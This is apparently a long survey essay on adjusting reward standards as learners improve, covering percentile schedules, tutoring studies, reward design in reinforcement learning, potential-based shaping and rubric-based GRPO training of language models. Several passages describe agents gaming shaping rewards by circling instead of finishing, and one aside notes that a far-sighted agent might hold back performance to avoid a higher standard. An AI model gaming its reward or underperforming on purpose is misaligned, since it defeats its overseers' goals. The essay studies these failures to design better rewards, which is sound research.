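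Many teachers and coaches reward only a personal best. In the formula, that means keeping every earlier attempt on record and setting k = m, which gives w = 1/(m + 1). A pupil who has made 19 attempts and isn't improving has a 1 in 20 chance of a reward on the next one, and after 99 attempts the chance is 1 in 100. Rewards therefore become rarer the longer the pupil is stuck. A percentile schedule keeps the reward rate steady, but it does so by lowering the standard when a learner's performance drops.

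Galbicka, in *Shaping in the 21st century*, recommended percentile schedules for use outside the laboratory because they let different trainers apply the same rule while still fitting the standard to each individual. The trainer must still choose how many earlier responses to compare each new one with. With only two, a new response can rank in only three places, so the trainer can set the chance of a reward only in steps of one third. A very long record includes old responses that no longer reflect what the learner can do.

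### What the rule does to rats and pigeons

Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, used the rule on 30 rats. Each rat could press a left lever as many times as it liked, and then one press on a right lever ended the trial. At first, a third of trials earned a food pellet no matter how often the rat had pressed the left lever, and most rats settled on about three presses.

The experimenters then set a target of 12 left presses. A trial earned food if its number of presses was closer to 12 than two-thirds of the rat's last 24 trials on the same side of 12. If the number tied with earlier ones, the computer gave food at random a third of the time, so a rat that never varied would still eat.

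The rats' average rose from about three presses to just over ten in roughly 20 sessions, while the share of trials that earned food stayed close to one third. A chart of food per trial would have shown almost none of this change.

Learning this made the rats press more for each pellet, and most of them also got less food per minute because their trials took longer. The most typical rats finished trials at about half their earlier rate. To get the most food for the least work, a rat should have pressed once on the left, once on the right and started again, but 29 of the 30 rats ended up near the target. The other rat reached about 12 presses within ten sessions, while its food supply fell sharply, and eventually went back to short trials.

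Galbicka and colleagues concluded that the rats were responding to what had just earned food rather than to how much food they were getting overall. The order of the trials fits this conclusion. After a trial of 8 to 16 presses, the next one tended to be shorter if the first had earned food, while a longer trial was more common if it had not. They add that these 30 rats were the latest of more than 100 animals trained under schedules of this kind, with similar results.

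Some rats learned much more slowly than others. One made almost nothing but single presses for about 15 sessions before its trials began to lengthen. Rats whose presses had varied more at the outset tended to reach half the target sooner (a correlation of −0.51 between variability and time taken, among the 26 that got there fairly quickly), though variability was a poor guide to how soon a rat would get closer to 12. The early advantage makes sense because a percentile rule can only pick out the best of what a learner already does, and it has nothing to pick from if the learner always does the same thing. A trainer might then have to reward variety itself. Machado (1989) developed a schedule for that purpose in *Operant conditioning of behavioral variability using a percentile reinforcement schedule*. His pigeons pecked two keys in patterns of four pecks, and the schedule compared each pattern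 with the ones before it.

The work required for each reward can also rise while the chance of reward stays the same. If each trial takes ten pecks instead of three, and a third of trials still earn food, the bird does more than three times the work for each reward. In Machado, Costa and Maia's *Directional Selection of Response Numerosity*, some pigeons stopped responding once the schedule had driven their average number of pecks high enough. A trainer who watches only the success rate could miss the increase in work until the learner quits.

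The rat experiment shows that a moving standard can teach something the learner wasn't doing before, but not that it teaches faster than a fixed one, because no rats worked under a fixed standard of 12. Rats that averaged three presses would presumably have gone hungry under it. A closer comparison, also missing, would have been to raise the standard by one press every few sessions for all the rats, regardless of how each was doing. If that had worked equally well, the benefit would have come from the small steps and not from matching them to the learner.

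### Pupils, students and smokers

With human learners, Athens, Vollmer and St. Peter Pipkin (2007), in *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, measured how long four students kept working at academic tasks, first without the schedule and then with it. They also varied how many earlier observations were used to set the standard, and the schedule worked best with 20, a relatively long record. With that many, the teacher can set the chance of a reward in steps of about 5%, and one unusually good or bad stretch hardly moves the standard. Four students are too few to show that 20 is the right number for other learners, and the study again compared the schedule with no schedule, not with a fixed standard.

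In *Dissecting the Percentile Schedule Equation*, Milyko (2011) varied w, the share of responses a schedule is designed to reward. College students did a simple computer task with w set to 10%, 50% or 90%. They sped up the most, and reached the highest speed and accuracy, under the 50% and 90% schedules, which had very similar effects. The 90% schedule again produced this pattern when the reward was the removal of something unpleasant.

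It's a little surprising that the 90% schedule did so well, since a learner who nearly always succeeds gets little information from the rewards. The variance of a pass-or-fail signal is w(1 − w), where w is the fraction of attempts rewarded. It is 0.25 when w is 0.5 but only 0.09 when w is 0.1 or 0.9. By that measure, students should have learned equally poorly under the strict (10%) and lenient (90%) schedules. Perhaps frequent rewards kept the students trying. If so, that is a reason to keep the standard within easy reach for people, but not for a computer program, which doesn't lose interest.

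Studies of smokers come closer to answering the question, because some of them compare a moving standard with a fixed one. They test contingency management, which pays people for evidence that they have stopped taking a drug. For smokers, the evidence is a breath carbon monoxide reading below 4 parts per million, which counts as a sign that they haven't smoked recently. A heavy smoker who cuts down by half earns nothing under this standard. In *Shaping smoking cessation using percentile schedules*, Lamb, Morral and colleagues tried to help smokers who were this far from the target by using these schedules to reward readings nearer to it.

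*Improving Contingency Management Programs for Addiction* describes an experiment that offered smokers a daily payment of $0 to $30 for five days. Some had to get below 4 parts per million, and others below half of their own usual reading. More people met the personal target, and larger payments also helped. But smokers who did get below 4 parts per million often stayed there even without payment, so for many of them the hard part seems to have been getting there once.

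If matching the standard to the learner's level speeds up learning, intermediate standards should help most with people who never reach the full one. *Shaping Smoking Cessation in Hard-to-Treat Smokers* tested this on 96 smokers who hadn't produced a single abstinent reading in ten visits. Those paid for intermediate progress were more likely to improve (p = 0.002). This is direct evidence that a moving standard works better than a fixed one.

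A later trial, *The effects of percentile versus fixed criterion schedules on smoking*, paid the same amount for a first abstinent reading under both schedules. The two groups were about equally likely to reach abstinence on at least one visit, but people with the fixed standard were more likely to maintain it afterward. Overall, the percentile schedule did not produce longer periods of abstinence than the fixed one, although it had in the earlier studies. Unequal first payments may explain the percentile schedule's advantage in those studies, but further trials would be needed to confirm this.

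Changing the standard changes what earns a reward, but it nearly always also changes how much reward the learner collects and when. A smoker who is paid for halving his intake, for example, collects more money than one who gets nothing until he quits. To isolate the effect of matching, an experimenter has to hold the payments equal, and the advantage of matching disappeared in the trial where payments were partly equalized.

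None of these studies tested an overseer's judgement, either. A formula set the standard, and the breath meter gave the same reading whoever held it. A person setting the standard by eye would need to notice improvement, which participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments judged much less accurately than ability.

### Help that changes and help that stays the same

Teachers face a similar problem when they decide how much help to give. Wood's view that learners do best when a teacher adjusts help to their performance has some experimental support. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (1978), Wood, Wood and Middleton had a tutor teach young children to build the block pyramid in one of four ways. With some children, the tutor gave more help after a failure and less after a success. The others got spoken instructions, demonstrations, or a mixture of the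 two that didn't depend on how they were doing. The children whose tutor had adjusted the help to their performance did best when they later built the pyramid alone.

This was one-to-one teaching of a small, well-defined task, and larger studies have found it harder to show that adjustment matters. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 144 experimental studies of software that helps students with open-ended problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The software raised scores by 0.46 standard deviations on average, which would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 68th percentile. The benefit was no larger when the help changed over time than when it stayed the same, and it did not depend on the rule used to change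 the help.

So fading may be less important than Pea thought, at least for scores. But his complaint about educational software applies here. If a program removes its prompts on a schedule, such as after the third lesson, without assessing what the student can do, there is no reason to expect much benefit. The meta-analysis could also easily miss a modest benefit because its studies differ in many other ways, such as the age of the students and the kind of test, but it does make a large benefit unlikely for software of this kind.

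Whether matching a human teacher's help to pupils' level speeds up learning seems to depend on how often the teacher steps in. In *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom*, Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues (2015) studied 30 teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15 during a five-lesson project on the European Union. Some of the teachers had been trained to fit their help to what each group of pupils understood. When teachers left the groups to work alone for long periods, closely fitted help led to better achievement, after the researchers adjusted for differences in effort. When teachers came round often, loosely fitted help worked better, perhaps because pupils who had to keep explaining their thinking had less time to think. An overseer has to find out a learner's level before matching feedback to it, and doing so can interrupt the learner's work.

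These are real overseers using their own judgement, which the percentile studies lack, but they adjusted help rather than reward. A pupil who stops getting hints loses some support, but he isn't told that an answer that was good yesterday is now bad.

### A teacher that recalculates the reward

In a simulation, a researcher can isolate the effect of the reward by training copies of the same program with a fixed reward and with one that changes. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) did this with two automated teachers in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*. ExpRD, from 2021, designs the reward once, before training. The newer ExpAdaRD redesigns it as the learner improves.

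Both choose the reward that scores highest on "informativeness", but they define it differently. For ExpAdaRD, the informativeness of a reward is how well the learner would do at the real task after updating its policy with that reward. Measuring this directly would mean running the learner's training algorithm on every candidate. Devidze and colleagues therefore derived an approximation that requires only the learner's current policy. In its simplest form, it is the average, over the situations and actions that the learner currently produces, of

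μ(s) × π(a|s) × [A(s, a) − A_avg(s)] × [R(s, a) − R_avg(s)]

The teacher has a target policy that is already good at the task, and μ(s) is how often an agent following that policy would be in situation s. The learner takes action a there with probability π(a|s). A(s, a) is the action's advantage in the real task, measured against the target policy, and R(s, a) is the candidate reward for it. A_avg and R_avg are the averages of A and R over the learner's current mix of actions. The product is positive when an action that is better than average in the real task also gets an above-average candidate reward.

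In the robot example, the charging dock is to the left of the fork. The target policy always turns left, so its value is 9, the advantage of left is 0 and the advantage of right is −9. A robot that turns each way half the time has an average advantage of −4.5, so left is 4.5 better than its average and right is 4.5 worse. The teacher considers adding 1 point for turning left and subtracting 1 for turning right, on top of the 10 for docking. These extra points average 0. If we set μ to 1, each direction contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 4.5 × 1 = 1.125, for a total of 2.25. One 0.5 comes from the formula and the other from taking the average.

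Without the extra points, the informativeness at the fork would be zero. The 10 points arrive one step later, and this version of the formula looks only at what the learner gets immediately. The value of the extra points also depends on how the robot currently behaves:

| Robot's chance of turning left | Informativeness of the extra points |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |

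A robot that nearly always turns left at the fork has little more to learn there. One that hardly ever turns left has a lot to learn, but like the rat that only made single presses, it rarely does what the extra point would encourage.

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the teacher finds the permitted reward with the highest informativeness for the learner's current policy, and the learner updates its policy by training on that reward. In practice, the teacher changes the reward less often than the learner changes its policy, to keep training stable.

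Two kinds of limit apply to the rewards the teacher may choose. The first is that no action can have a higher advantage, measured against the target policy, than it has in the real task. This prevents the reward from making a bad action look good. At the fork, turning right must remain at least 9 points worse than turning left. The extra points meet this requirement because they make it 11 points worse. If the target policy is optimal for the real task, this limit keeps it optimal under the new reward.

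The other limit keeps the reward simple enough for a person to read. In the first of the two test tasks, Room, an agent has to cross a grid of four rooms to a goal in the corner. The teacher has to divide the grid into nine three-by-three blocks, plus the goal, and give the same reward for a given action anywhere in a block. With four possible actions, that leaves 40 numbers to choose. The best action may differ between squares in the same block, so the teacher has to compromise, and the informativeness formula gives more weight to squares that the learner visits and hasn't yet mastered.

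In the other task, LineK, the agent moves along a line and must pick up a key before going to the goal. Both tasks originally give 10 points, only for finishing. Devidze and colleagues trained agents with the original reward, a reward that stayed within the limits but wasn't designed to be informative, ExpRD's fixed reward, or ExpAdaRD's changing reward. They always measured performance by the original reward, so the score didn't change along with the standard.

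ExpAdaRD's learners reached good behaviour fastest in both tasks, both with a single learner that began by choosing at random and with a group of learners that had five different starting policies. In Room, the researchers had made the group's learners take a wrong action at the doorways half the time. The advantage of the changing reward was larger with this group.

That result is consistent with the idea that matching helps, but the experiment changes two things at once. Unlike the fixed rewards, ExpAdaRD's reward is fitted to each learner's starting policy and then keeps changing. The experiment doesn't include a teacher that fits a reward to each learner at the start and then keeps it fixed, which would show how much of the gain comes from the initial fitting and how much from the later changes. Devidze and colleagues also point out that their tasks are simple and that changing rewards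 could make learning unstable.

They also prove a result for an idealised case where the only limit on rewards is a maximum size, and the learner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Such a learner reaches the behaviour the teacher wants in a number of rounds that grows only in proportion to the number of available actions, however many situations there are. But the teacher already knows the right action for every situation and can reward it immediately, so this is closer to telling the learner what to do than to teaching it.

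The simulations also give the teacher information that a human overseer lacks. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a teacher that has the optimal policy and its value function, and that continuously observes the learner's policy. A human overseer usually can't say how good each action is in every situation, and if she could, she might not need to train an agent at all. She also sees only what the learner does, not how likely it was to take other actions. Devidze and colleagues say that a good but imperfect target policy can be enough, so the teacher may not need the optimal one. The simulations show how much a well-informed teacher could gain by adjusting the reward, and a human overseer would probably gain less.

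### Fresh judgements of fresh behaviour

Overseers of AI systems often give feedback by comparing two pieces of behaviour and picking the better one. A program called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the predictions. An overseer can make all her comparisons before this training begins or keep making them as the agent changes. If she keeps making them, she judges what the agent does now instead of what it did as a beginner, even if her standard stays the same.

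Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, training agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. They compared their usual method, collecting labels throughout training, with collecting all the labels at the start. The early labels worked poorly. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. An untrained agent rarely wins a point, so the early labels taught the reward model only part of what makes play good, and the agent then pursued that part.

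In this comparison, a program produced the labels from the true score, so the result can't be explained by labels getting better through practice or worse through boredom. The two sides of the comparison differed only in which behaviour the program labelled.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar benefit with human raters. They gave the raters updated language models about once a week and retrained on the new comparisons. To rule out the effect of having more data, they also compared two training sets of the same size, one with only early comparisons and one that included newer ones. People preferred the model whose training set included newer comparisons.

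*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the feedback doesn't have to be completely up to date. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems and open-ended instructions. Some models learned from answers generated once, before training, some from new answers at every step, and some from answers refreshed occasionally. Occasional refreshing worked about as well as continuous refreshing, and both worked far better than none. This is encouraging for a human overseer, who could work in batches. But no person judged the answers during training. A program checked the mathematics, and a fixed reward model scored everything else.

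All this supports looking at the learner's current behaviour, which is different from expecting more of the learner. When an overseer compares two pieces of work, most changes in her standard don't show in her choice. Suppose she would once have given two essays 7 and 5 out of ten, but has become stricter and would now give them 5 and 3. She still picks the same essay. If she were giving marks instead, the better essay would now get the 5 that the worse one used to get, which is the kind of change that misled TAMER.

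Testing whether overseers speed up learning by raising their standards would require three groups. In the first, overseers would raise the standard whenever they chose. In the second, they would follow a written standard, and in the third, the standard would rise on a fixed schedule, regardless of the learner's performance. All the learners would need to receive about the same amount of reward and take the same final test. The smoking trials come closest to this design, but a formula adjusted the standard in those trials, and their results conflict.

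## When does a changing reward change what is worth doing?

An adjusted reward can affect what a learner ends up doing as well as how fast it learns. The return that a program maximises includes any points an overseer adds as encouragement. If those points add up to more than the reward for the task itself, the program can get a higher return by leaving the task unfinished, as the virtual dogs did when they went back and forth collecting praise.

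### How a reward for progress pays for going in circles

Suppose an agent stands two steps from a goal and has a discount factor of 0.9. The overseer gives it 1 point for each step forward, nothing for a step back, and a bonus of 3 for reaching the goal, which ends the task. If the agent goes straight to the goal, it earns 1 point on the first step and 4 on the second, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

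The agent could instead step forward, step back, and repeat this for ever. It would then earn 1 point on every second step, and each point would be worth 0.9² = 0.81 times as much as the previous one:

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

So the agent collects more reward by never reaching the goal. The overseer rewards progress but doesn't penalize losing it, so the agent can repeatedly undo a step and be rewarded for taking it again. Reaching the goal would end these rewards.

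Whether circling pays depends on how much the agent values later rewards:

| Discount factor γ | Going to the goal | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 4.96 | 50.25 |

The agent switches from finishing to circling when the discount factor γ rises above about 0.88. A larger bonus would make it finish again, but the overseer would have to know how large. The minimum is 3.74 at γ = 0.9 and about 49 at γ = 0.99.

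In the best-known real case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot soccer, where a player that gets extra reward for reaching the ball can earn more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring.

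### Charging for lost ground

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the extra reward, and found a form that avoids them. The overseer first gives every situation s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for situations that she considers more promising. She then adds the following amount to the ordinary reward whenever the agent moves from s to a new situation s′:

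F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, she could set the potential to minus the distance from the goal, which makes it −2 at the start, −1 one step from the goal and 0 at the goal. Rewards based on this potential would replace her old point for each step forward.

| Move | Extra reward F |
|---|---|
| From two steps away to one | 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1 |
| From one step away to the goal | 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1.0 |
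| From one step away back to two | 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8 |

Going to the goal now earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 2.0 in extra reward. One lap of the circle earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and endless laps earn 0.38/(1 − 0.81), which is also exactly 2.0. Each lap still adds a little reward, but circling forever earns no more extra reward than going straight to the goal. The two courses differ only in the bonus, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 at the start, so going to the goal earns 4.7 in total and circling earns 2.0.

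The two sums match because almost everything in them cancels. Here is the extra reward for the first three steps of any journey, with each step discounted in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second step adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes, because the middle collapses and leaves only the two ends:

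γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The last potential adds nothing to the total, because the factor in front of it shrinks to zero if the journey goes on forever, and the potential itself is zero if the journey ends at the goal. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀), which is 2.0 in the example. It depends only on where the agent started, so it can't make one course of action better than another.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. If a change to the reward does anything other than add a difference in potential, add a constant, or multiply all rewards by a positive number, it can make a worse policy look best in some environment. An overseer who knows her environment can safely make some other changes. For example, the original point for each step forward isn't a difference in potential, but it does no harm in the two-step task if the bonus is 4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation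 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by working out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

### Changing the potential during training

The 1999 theorem assumes that the potentials stay fixed. An overseer who watches a learner will often want to change them, perhaps because she discovers that a square she thought promising is a dead end. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that she may do this as often as she likes if she uses

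F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in the old situation and t′ is the time at which it arrived in the new one. The sum telescopes as before, because each step subtracts exactly the potential that the previous step added.

The overseer therefore has to record the potential she used when the agent arrived and subtract that number when it leaves, even if she has since changed her mind. Suppose she values the square next to the goal at −1 when the agent arrives, but lowers it to −4 before the agent moves on. If she subtracts the new value, stepping back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 4 = 2.2 instead of −0.8. If this happens on every lap, circling is worth about 16.2 and going to the goal only 7.4. If she subtracts the recorded value of −1, they are worth 2.0 and 4.7 again, so going to the goal is better despite her change of mind.

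She also has to use the learner's own discount factor, γ. Suppose she mistakenly gives a dead end beside the start a potential of 10. An agent that enters it gets 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11 at once, then 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for each further step it stays. After discounting, these penalties add up to −9, so the total is the usual 2.0. If she leaves out γ and uses the plain difference in potential as the reward, the agent gets 12 for entering and loses nothing by staying. It will stay there forever, because going to the goal would give it only 4.6.

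The goal's potential must also stay at zero. If the overseer lowers every potential by 5, including the goal's, the extra reward for circling rises to 7.0, while going to the goal earns 5.65 even with the bonus. Lowering every potential except the goal's would have added 5 to the reward for both behaviors.

Before 2012, some researchers thought that an agent couldn't settle on a policy until its shaping reward had settled. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal. Some agents also received shaping from potentials that the program drew at random each time an agent entered a square, so the shaping never settled. In one version, the potentials ranged from 0 to 50 everywhere. In the other, they ranged from 0 to the square's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Over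 100 repetitions, all the agents learned the 41-step route, although those with random shaping took longer.

This result is relevant to the idea that human feedback resembles the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues treat the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), as an estimate of the advantage. This error is the ordinary reward plus a shaping reward whose potential, V, changes as the agent improves.

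In the two-step task, suppose the bonus of 3 is the only ordinary reward and the agent already goes straight to the goal. V is then 2.7 at the start and 3 on the next square. Both forward steps have an advantage of zero, and the step back has an advantage of 0.9 × 2.7 − 3 = −0.57. An agent that tried to collect as much of this feedback as possible would get 0 for going to the goal and −2.7 for circling. The gap is 2.7 points, just as it was with the distance potential. A trainer could thus let her praise fade to nothing without giving the agent any reason to circle, provided that her scolding for lost ground was strong enough. (If V changes between two steps, she would also have to subtract the earlier value, but the error is small when the agent learns slowly.)

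People scolded the virtual dogs too little for losing ground, so the feedback that gave the dogs a reason to circle can't have been an exact advantage.

### What the guarantee leaves open

By the theorem, shaping doesn't change which behavior is best under the ordinary reward, so it can't repair a proxy reward that fails to measure what the overseer wants. If she keeps her original scheme of 1 point for each step forward and adds the shaping reward, going to the goal is worth 6.6 and circling is worth 7.26, so the agent still circles.

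Many of the adjustments in earlier sections also fall outside the theorem, which covers an overseer who revises her hints about how to reach a fixed goal. Skinner raised the line for his pigeon to change what was worth doing. An overseer who raises the pass mark in this way has to judge whether the new mark is closer to what she wants.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a fixed potential affects learning in the same way as adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates of its action values. The overseer is in effect giving the agent a first guess. A good guess speeds up learning, but the agent needs time to unlearn a bad one, as in the maze. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence fails for changing potentials, since a first guess can't include what the overseer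 learns later.

Even a sensible potential can mislead an agent early in learning. Suppose the potential is again minus the distance, and the agent is 20 steps from the goal. A step forward earns 0.9 × (−19) + 20 = 2.9, and a step back earns 0.9 × (−21) + 20 = 1.1. If the agent's initial estimates are all zero and it tries a step back first, that step will have a higher estimate than any untried action, and the agent may repeat it for a while.

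A 2025 extension of the theorem shows that the overseer can deal with this by adding a constant to the potential, without altering the agent's initial estimates. Adding 20 to every potential except the goal's lowers the extra reward by 2 for each step that doesn't reach the goal. From 20 steps away, a step forward then earns 0.9 and a step back earns −0.9. But from two steps away, a step forward earns −0.9, so a constant that gives the right signs far from the goal can give the wrong ones close to it.

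The guarantee is also weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping then preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own policy. But a task can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents could take a safe 5 points or try to coordinate, which earned 10 if they matched and −10 if they didn't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate in fewer than 10% of cases. With random shaping, they coordinated more often, simply because it changed what they tried. Shaping could presumably lead agents to a worse equilibrium in another game in the same way.

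### Short-sighted learners

Potential-based shaping requires an overseer who assigns a number to every situation and consistently bases rewards on changes in that number. People who press "good" and "bad" buttons don't do this. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that such feedback works best as information about an action's value. That value already includes later consequences, so a learner that adds up the feedback over time counts those consequences twice. One remedy is a learner that considers only immediate feedback, such as TAMER.

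Knox and Stone ran two experiments on how short-sighted a learner should be, which they reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and again, with several new ones, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). They suspected that far-sighted learners would get stuck in positive reward cycles because trainers are generous. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of them were training *Tetris* programs that couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

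The first experiment used recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. Knox and Stone turned each person's feedback into a fixed reward function, then trained new agents on it with different discount factors. The agents performed as badly as possible under all 19 reward functions with γ = 1, and under 18 with γ = 0.99. These failing agents collected more predicted human reward than the agents that climbed the hill. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained with γ = 1, and all five went in circles. But the original trainers were teaching a short-sighted learner, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one.

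In the second experiment, people trained the learner whose discount factor was being tested. Knox and Stone recruited them online to teach a simulated robot a 19-step route through a 30-square grid, and randomly assigned each to one of five discount factors. Of the 42 people in the final analysis, 35 had created at least one positive reward cycle. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

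Trainers did try to adapt. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most of them gave more punishment than reward, while everyone who trained the fully short-sighted learner gave more reward. One person whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9 said that only the punishment key seemed to work. Because Knox and Stone assigned the learners at random, the difference between groups is good evidence that trainers respond to what a learner does with their feedback. This is hard to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' finding that people kept rewarding dogs that exploited their praise. Perhaps people notice that praise isn't working but don't see which praise is causing the problem. Even in Knox and Stone's experiment, half of the people who gave mostly punishment still left a positive reward cycle.

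Short-sightedness has a cost, because the trainer has to teach every move. The agent learns which step she likes on each square but has no idea where the steps lead. A far-sighted agent can work out a route from knowing where the goal is. (It can also work out that good performance today may bring a higher standard tomorrow, which gives it a reason to hold back.)

To measure the loss, Knox and Stone needed far-sighted agents that had learned the task. They therefore had the robot return to the start each time it reached the goal, so that it could keep collecting reward instead of ending the task. In the two-step example, an agent that goes to the goal would then collect its 4.6 every two steps, for a total of 4.6/(1 − 0.81), or about 24.2, against 5.26 for circling. The agent no longer gives up future reward by reaching the goal, so it has a reason to get there even when the trainer is generous.

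The change worked, and with 107 new trainers, success was about the same for all discount factors below 1. Knox and Stone then blocked the route that the successful agents had learned, two squares before the goal. With γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way. Only 1 of 14 did with γ = 0.9, and none did with a lower discount factor. When started from each of ten squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal every time. The blocked route is the cleaner test, because some of these agents may have visited the ten squares during training.

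These agents could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is feasible in a grid of 30 squares but not in a large task. Knox and Stone then tested a planning method that mostly updates the values of squares near the agent. The typical agent using it took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for agents that updated every square. The trainer's generosity is again the likely cause. Her praise raised the values of nearby squares while distant squares kept their initial value of zero, so the agent tended to stay where it had already been.

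## How are written grading criteria revised while a language model trains?

In earlier experiments with robots, dogs and simulated cars, a program could check whether the learner had reached its goal. A program cannot check most writing this way, since two good answers to a health question, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common. To train language models on such tasks, researchers use rubrics that a person or a model writes in advance. A second language model, the judge, marks which criteria each output satisfies. Since 2025, several groups have also had one language model revise the rubric while another trains on it.

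### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Each criterion has a weight w, and the judge gives it a mark c, which is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the output earns:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

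They set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one essential, one important and one optional criterion. An answer that misses only the optional one earns 1.7/2.0 = 0.85. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 20 criteria counts for no more than a prompt with seven. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) use a variant that allows negative weights for faults and divides by the total of the positive weights only.

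Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that physicians wrote grading criteria for. A small model scored 23.9% after training on a judge's overall mark out of ten, 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge read a whole rubric before giving a single mark. This last method worked better overall than the formula, though the formula makes it easier to see why an output earned its reward. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can help even in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, because a correct answer may rest on spurious reasoning.

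### Grading on a curve

Gunjal and colleagues trained their model with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), as did most of the researchers who have since tried revising rubrics. The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge gives each one a reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

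The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO replaces V with the group mean, so it doesn't need a critic.

GRPO therefore adjusts its feedback to the learner's level even if nobody changes the rubric. The same output can have a positive advantage early in training and a negative one later, like the middle action in the three-action example. The trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' work would have had to make this adjustment by judgement.

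But grading on a curve compares outputs only on the criteria in the rubric. Suppose the judge grades four outputs on three equally weighted criteria. All four meet A, outputs 1 and 2 meet B, and none meets C. The rewards are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Criterion A is saturated. It adds 1/3 to every reward and to the mean, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward. Deleting A would not change the four advantages. C also cancels, because no output meets it yet, but there is more reason to keep it, since it will affect the advantages as soon as one output does.

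Training on a prompt stays at full strength until the last criterion saturates, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, however small. For example, four outputs with rewards of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. As criteria saturate, the remaining ones determine more of what the model learns. Once they have all saturated, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

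Now suppose the overseer has a new criterion, D, which only output 1 meets. The table shows the reward, with the advantage in brackets, if she replaces A with D, replaces B with D, or adds D to the list.

| Criteria | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/3 (+1.00) | 2/3 (+1.00) | 1/3 (−1.00) | 1/3 (−1.00) | 0.50 |
| D, B, C | 2/3 (+1.51) | 1/3 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.90) | 0.25 |
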